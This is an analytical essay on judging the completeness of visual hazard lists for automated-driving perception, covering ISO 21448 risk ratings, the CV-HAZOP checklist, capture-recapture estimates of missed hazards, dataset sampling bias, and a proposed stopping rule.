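Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe an example from driver assistance. A hands-off function steers the car on divided highways with clear lane markings, while the driver remains responsible. Perception software checks whether the road meets these conditions. If it misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the function may switch on and the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs manual steering.

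The team first did a conventional hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and rated unintended activation as QM, the lowest rating. They then did a separate SOTIF assessment of the same event and found a hazard that could cause severe injuries (S2) but that drivers can normally control (C2). ISO 21448 requires a further look at the remaining risk in that case. Finally, they used a cause tree to trace the hazard to a possible hidden problem in what the network had learned. They therefore required different kinds of sensing to keep the function within its permitted area.

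The event could still cause harm despite its QM rating. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, S2 and C2 give QM only if the situation has a low or very low probability. The rating rises to ASIL A at medium probability and ASIL B at high probability. A team that stopped at QM might never examine the training data. But the case study does not establish how large the risk is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that it exceeds the acceptable limit.

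Entries from a visual hazard list would fit at the ends of the cause tree's branches. A cause such as "the network learned lane markings badly" is too vague to test, but low sun on worn paint, wet joints in concrete, and old markings beside new ones are specific enough to collect images of. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend linking every cause at the end of a branch to a class of driving scenarios, with targets for coverage and statistical confidence.

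A team doing a combined analysis of one of these hazards, low sun on worn paint, might first count the training pictures that show it and have a second person check their labels, since annotators may have guessed where the paint was. It would make sure that the test pictures come from different roads than the training pictures, then measure how often the network misses the lane, how confident it is when it does, and how long the misses last. It would count misses on bends separately from misses on straight roads, where the car has more time to recover. After each retraining, the team would repeat the measurements on the same pictures and add some new ones, because repeated use of a test set also leaks information into development.

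Abrecht and colleagues chose their four categories partly so that data engineers, machine-learning engineers and safety engineers could divide the concerns. They report that a publicly funded German project, Safe AI for Automated Driving, used the earlier list to structure its safety argument and develop countermeasures. An optical specialist may know which reflections a windscreen produces but not how the annotators labelled them, so the people doing the two analyses need to meet at least once.

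## Judging whether a hazard list is complete

A team compiling a hazard list must eventually decide whether to stop searching. Calling the list "complete" can mean three different things, and a guideword study supports some of these claims better than others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What a guideword study can do |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts considered every combination of parameter and guideword | A written record for each combination | Establish it |
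| The parameters describe the whole system | Physical reasoning, and real failures that fit the model | Argue for it |
| The list contains every hazard in the world | No amount of evidence is enough | Not prove it |

The number of combinations of guideword and parameter is finite, so a team can work through them all. CV-HAZOP had 884, and Zendel and colleagues describe a systematic investigation of each one. An outsider cannot check this because the public checklist does not record the rejected combinations. For example, it has no row for "reverse" under the transparency of the medium. The analysts may have found no meaning for that combination or may have overlooked it. A worksheet with a short reason for every rejection would show which happened.

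Physics supports the claim that the parameters describe the whole system. Everything a camera records about a scene arrives as light, which is a good argument that the seven locations cover the whole route. The argument is weaker for the 52 parameters, because no law of physics fixes how many properties describe a lamp or a lens. The model also omits how developers train and test a network, so it has no natural place for problems such as leaked test data.

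No study can prove that a list contains every hazard, partly because a combination of guideword and parameter can have more meanings than the analysts think of. "As well as", applied to transparency, produced two opposite entries, and there is no rule for when to stop looking for a third. New things also appear on the roads, such as shared electric scooters, which were not yet common in European cities when the team compiled its list.

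### Checks within the CV-HAZOP team

At least three of the authors covered each location. How much this helps depends on how hard a hazard is to think of. Suppose that each analyst has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a certain hazard, independently of the others. The probability that all three miss it is

0.4³ = 6.4 per cent.

If three analysts each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hazard, independently of one another, the probability that all three miss it is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. (The 10 per cent figure is illustrative.) Using several analysts therefore protects poorly against hazards that would hardly occur to anyone with their training, although it protects well against simple oversights.

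The three analysts discussed and merged their results, then removed the duplicates, which would have been useful evidence of how complete the list was. If most entries had each come from only one analyst, a fourth would probably have added many more, but a fourth with similar training would probably have added few if all three had found most of the entries. The 2015 paper gives no figure for the agreement between analysts, and no later publication appears to supply one.

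The matrix of meaningful combinations, the most detailed summary that the team published, shows the percentage of parameters for which somebody found at least one meaning, for each guideword and location. "No", "more" and "less" score 100 per cent at all seven locations, but a cell at 100 per cent can still lack the most dangerous meaning. The matrix in the 2015 paper also has no column for "early / late", so readers cannot see how many of the 52 combinations with that guideword had a meaning.

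Zendel and colleagues call the checklist "exhaustive" in their introduction but write in their conclusion that it is "not considered final". The two statements are compatible if "exhaustive" refers only to the combinations. But they also propose in the introduction to ensure that a test dataset is complete by including all relevant hazards from the list. Such a dataset is complete relative to the list, but the list itself may be missing hazards. In the abstract of his 2023 dissertation, Zendel still calls it an open challenge to determine which aspects are necessary for testing robustness. He makes the more modest claim there that the checklist is a way to plan datasets, compare them and find gaps.

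The list was expected to grow with lessons from evaluations, tests and systems in use. This is the right way to treat a list that nobody can finish, but it works only if people send in additions and someone enters them. The numbering of the entries has not changed, so there is little sign that this has happened.

### Lists made by other routes

A second list can reveal gaps in the first if different people made it using a different method. The best candidate is the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), which starts from the premise that an automated vehicle can meet infinitely many situations, but only a limited number of physical principles govern how it handles them. Its committee had members from companies such as Toyota, Honda and Nissan and advisers from suppliers such as Denso, whereas CV-HAZOP had no contributor from a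 car maker.

The framework covers cameras, millimetre-wave radar and LiDAR. For each sensor, engineers list the factors that could disturb perception, grouped by whether they are on the vehicle or sensor, in the surroundings, or on the object to be detected. They then list the ways the signal can go wrong. For a camera, these include light that is too weak, too strong or partly missing, reflection, refraction, flicker, blur and noise. The engineers cross the two lists in a matrix and choose from each column one or a few factors that have a strong effect and occur often. The framework describes eleven disturbances in detail, three of them for cameras: a partly hidden image, low contrast caused by something between the camera and the object, and overexposure.

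The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association says this approach can cover all the safety-relevant root causes for a given driving task. That is plausible for the columns, which follow from the physics of the signal, but the rows come from engineers' knowledge of roads and vehicles, so they can have gaps just as the CV-HAZOP parameters can. Choosing one representative per column also assumes that the factors in that column affect a detector in similar ways, which is doubtful for learned systems.

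Some rows of the radar matrix closely resemble CV-HAZOP entries. Floating seeds correspond to a cloud of pollen or small leaves (entry 245), dry dirt on the sensor to dried mud on a lens (916), and a cracked sensor surface to a cracked lens (921). Other rows have no obvious counterpart. Low tyre pressure and a shifted load can tilt a sensor, but the CV-HAZOP model contains no vehicle, so it could include only the effect, a tilted camera. Before comparing two lists, analysts have to decide how finely to divide hazards, because that determines whether low tyre pressure is a missing hazard or merely one cause of a tilted camera.

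Nobody appears to have published a figure for the overlap between the Japanese list and CV-HAZOP. The closest measurement is by Hu and colleagues, who mapped 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 distortions to the CV-HAZOP catalogue. This is weak evidence of completeness, because none of the distortions tests the catalogue's sections on objects. Zendel and colleagues carried out a HAZOP of LiDAR and found that it shares many risk factors with cameras, but some of the same people wrote both that list and CV-HAZOP.

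Other groups derive triggering conditions from a taxonomy. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a database from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. It divides environmental conditions into categories such as weather and illumination, and weather into conditions such as rain, snow and fog, each graded light, medium or heavy. They used the database to analyse a robot that brakes for obstacles detected by four laser scanners. In their analysis, the scanners could detect heavy fog as an obstacle, and heavy rain could lengthen the braking distance.

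Such a tree makes some gaps easy to see, for example when it has a branch for snow but none for hail. But it has a single entry for heavy rain, while a visual hazard list would separate drops on the lens from reflections on the road. The tree also includes slippery asphalt, which a visual hazard list omits because slipperiness does not change the image. A low overlap between two such lists may therefore reflect their different purposes. To compare them fairly, analysts should first remove the entries outside their shared scope.

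An ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, lets a program combine conditions automatically. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) uses one to link driving scenarios, system weaknesses and hazardous manoeuvres to generate triggering conditions. The program can find combinations that people would skip, but only among concepts that somebody has entered. For example, if the ontology has no term for a mirror, no combination will include one. Wan also writes that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

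Accident records are a more independent check, because nobody had to imagine the events. The Japanese framework has 58 basic traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and proposes to test them against categories of real accidents, using data from Germany, the United States and Japan. An accident that fits none of the 58 would reveal a gap. The framework describes this check for traffic scenarios, not for perception disturbances. A report that two cars collided at a junction usually does not state whether a reflection caused a perception error. The association warns that shared data containing only images and vehicle paths may not show why a vehicle misinterpreted a scene. To check a list of visual hazards, engineers need recordings of the camera images and the software's interpretation of them.

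### Estimating the hazards that nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture and recapture, works for two teams that search for hazards separately. Suppose that team A finds 60 hazards, team B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) Team B has found half of A's hazards. If it finds half of all hazards, its 50 are half of the total, so

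estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the teams know 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 hazards, which leaves about 20 that neither has found. The estimate has a standard error of

√(60 × 50 × (60 − 30) × (50 − 30) / 30³) ≈ 8,

so a total anywhere between about 84 and 116 would be compatible with the two lists.

This range is correct only if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. People who took the same courses and read the same papers think of the same hazards, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Imagine 150 hazards, of which 70 are obvious and 80 obscure. Each team finds 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 5 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, each list then has

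0.8 × 70 + 0.05 × 80 = 60 hazards,

and the two lists share

0.8² × 70 + 0.05² × 80 = 45.

The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The teams know 75 hazards, so they would conclude that about five are missing, when 75 are actually missing.

The result is therefore a rough lower limit when the teams have similar backgrounds. A better second team would include people with different experience, such as a windscreen engineer, a lorry driver or someone who labels images. But if one team looks only at lenses and the other only at traffic, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimate will be far too high.

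The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same. In the invented example, a strict reviewer might treat "low sun" and "glare on a wet road" as different hazards and accept only 25 matches, which raises the estimate to 120. A lenient reviewer who accepts 40 matches gets an estimate of 75. The reviewer should write the matching rules before seeing the lists, and a second person should repeat part of the matching.

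If the analysts' separate worksheets still exist, the CV-HAZOP team could make such an estimate for each location by counting how many analysts found each entry, without a new search.

### Counting new hazards as the search continues

A third check is whether new hazards become rarer. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, provides data from four workshops in which 16 developers and test engineers analysed ten scenes from 192 minutes of video recorded in Hamburg. They used guidewords such as "too late" and "too little" to turn the car's intended manoeuvre into a hazardous one, then looked for conditions that could cause it. They found 122 conditions in all, including faded lane markings and a cyclist whose clothes hardly stand out from the background.

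| Workshop | Experts | Conditions recorded | Conditions per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 31 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 26 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 42 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 10.5 |

The records add up to 162, presumably because some conditions came up more than once. The yield per expert hardly changed, so the experts showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, Zhu refined the method between workshops and used new scenes each time, which would also keep the yield up. In the fourth workshop, 43 of the 63 records came from a session that used no scene and was planned to last only 20 minutes. A change of method can therefore produce many entries even late in a search.

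Only 15 of the 122 conditions appeared in more than one scene. Zhu takes this as a sign that the method responds to the details of each scene, and writes that a larger study would have to show whether new conditions become rarer. She did find saturation at a coarser level, because all 122 fit into eight groups that recur across the scenes, such as occlusion and road condition. This is only limited reassurance, because broad groups can soon cover every new entry even when many specific hazards are still missing. A team should count new hazards at the level of detail it needs for a test image.

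The experts' background may also have shaped the list. Sixty conditions involve moving objects and only five involve digital information, such as an unstable mobile network, and Zhu mentions the participants' expertise as one possible reason. More workshops with similar experts could eventually turn up no new conditions and still miss the ones such experts tend to overlook.

Driving data can supplement the workshops. If new hazards turn up at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, independently of one another, the probability of finding none in *D* kilometres is

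exp(−*r* × *D*).

If new hazards appear at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of meeting none in *D* kilometres falls to 5 per cent when *r* × *D* is about 3. So if a test car covers 100,000 kilometres without a new hazard, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 per 100,000 kilometres. That is rare for one car, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year could still meet new hazards up to 4,500 times a year.

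The calculation also assumes that the test routes resemble later use. Driving a hundred thousand kilometres in a dry summer reveals little about hazards in snow. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association similarly objects that what long test drives reveal depends on the surroundings and the vehicle. The count also includes only hazards that somebody notices.

### Why no image set is large enough

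Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that even a huge set of test images cannot provide a reliable error rate, because people do not select the images at random. Take a detector that misses 1 per cent of objects in clear air and 20 per cent in fog. If 5 per cent of the objects it meets on the road are in fog, it misses

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent overall.

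If only 0.5 per cent of the objects in the test set are in fog, the measured rate is 1.1 per cent. Collecting ten times as many images in the same way leaves that figure unchanged. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The general formula uses *N* for the number of images that the system could ever receive, *n* for the number in the test set, and ρ for the correlation between an image's inclusion in the set and the model's success on it. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

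E[ρ²] × ((*N* − 1) / *n*) × (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the model's success from image to image, at most 1/4. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Selection by people usually does not, and because *N* is so large, a minute correlation is enough to do damage. If *N* is 10^20, *n* is a million and ρ is one hundred-millionth, the squared error can reach

10^−16 × 10^14 × 1/4 = 0.0025,

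which corresponds to an error of 5 percentage points. A random sample of just 100 images would be as accurate. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people, not chosen at random, that was worth no more than a random sample of ten.

The paper concludes that adding images will not reduce the error, because the error's upper limit does not depend on *n* as long as the set contains less than half of all possible images. This goes slightly too far, since a constant upper limit does not prove that the actual error is constant, and for a fixed ρ the formula gives a smaller error as *n* grows. The paper's more convincing point is that nobody can calculate ρ from the test set alone, so a tester cannot know whether the error is tiny or 20 percentage points.

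Goldman and Tsotsos write that a dataset will differ greatly from a random sample no matter how many factors its makers control for. This argument also applies to hazard-based datasets, because a hazard checklist is a long list of such factors. Testers even introduce a correlation on purpose by choosing images on which they expect the program to fail.

Hazard tests are meant to find weaknesses, not to estimate an error rate. One clear failure on a picture with glare proves that the program can fail in glare, no matter how the tester found the picture, but a success proves much less. Engineers can use the list to build a structured argument in which they name each known hazard, show the test result, and state what they did about any failure, such as adding a radar or lowering the car's speed. They still need separate evidence about how often the car fails and about hazards missing from the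 list.

Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases in which someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, such as road vehicles, for which they give a target of at most one failure in 100 million hours of driving. They accept that random sampling is sometimes possible, for instance from all the X-ray images that one hospital takes in a year. Likewise, a shuttle bus operator could record images at random moments along the bus's fixed route. These images would be a fair sample of that route in that year, but not of another town.

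### What ISO 21448 asks about unknown scenarios

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous. Developers have to evaluate and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard does not require a complete list of scenarios, which would be impossible to produce.

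A guideword study turns some unknown scenarios into known ones. If analysts think of a lorry with a mirror-like tank, for example, engineers can test the camera on it and change the system if it fails. The scenarios that remain unknown need a different kind of evidence, such as random drives and reports from cars in use. Since nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, Zhu recommends defining a criterion for when the list from her own method is sufficient. In the context of ISO 21448, that criterion is a reasonably low remaining risk.

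### A stopping rule

An expert in Zhu's workshops said it was "sometimes difficult to decide when we are 'done' with a scenario". A reviewer could use the following rule, which combines the checks above. Its thresholds are examples, and a fast car needs stricter ones than a slow robot.

1. The worksheet has an entry or a reason for rejection for every combination of parameter and guideword.
2. Two teams with different backgrounds have searched separately. By capture and recapture, they know at least 90 per cent of the estimated total, and both have discussed every severe hazard that only one of them found.
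3. The reviewer draws 59 perception failures at random from recent driving in the intended area, none of which the teams have seen. Each failure matches an entry that is specific enough to describe a test image.

If all 59 failures match, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that unlisted hazards cause fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded failures. The calculation is the same as for 59 test images of a single hazard. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent requires 299 matching failures. Matches to vague entries such as "models are incomplete" do not count, since almost any failure would fit them.

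If a failure matches no entry on the list, the team adds one and asks why the search missed it. If the cause was a missing parameter, the team adds the parameter and applies all the guidewords to it. The reviewer then draws 59 new failures. The team needs to limit the number of attempts in advance, because if it keeps trying it will eventually pass by luck. If unlisted hazards cause 5 per cent of failures and the added entries do not change that, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 14 per cent.

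The result applies to one camera, one vehicle and one area of operation. The team reopens the list when any of these changes, or when a car in use fails in a way that no entry describes.
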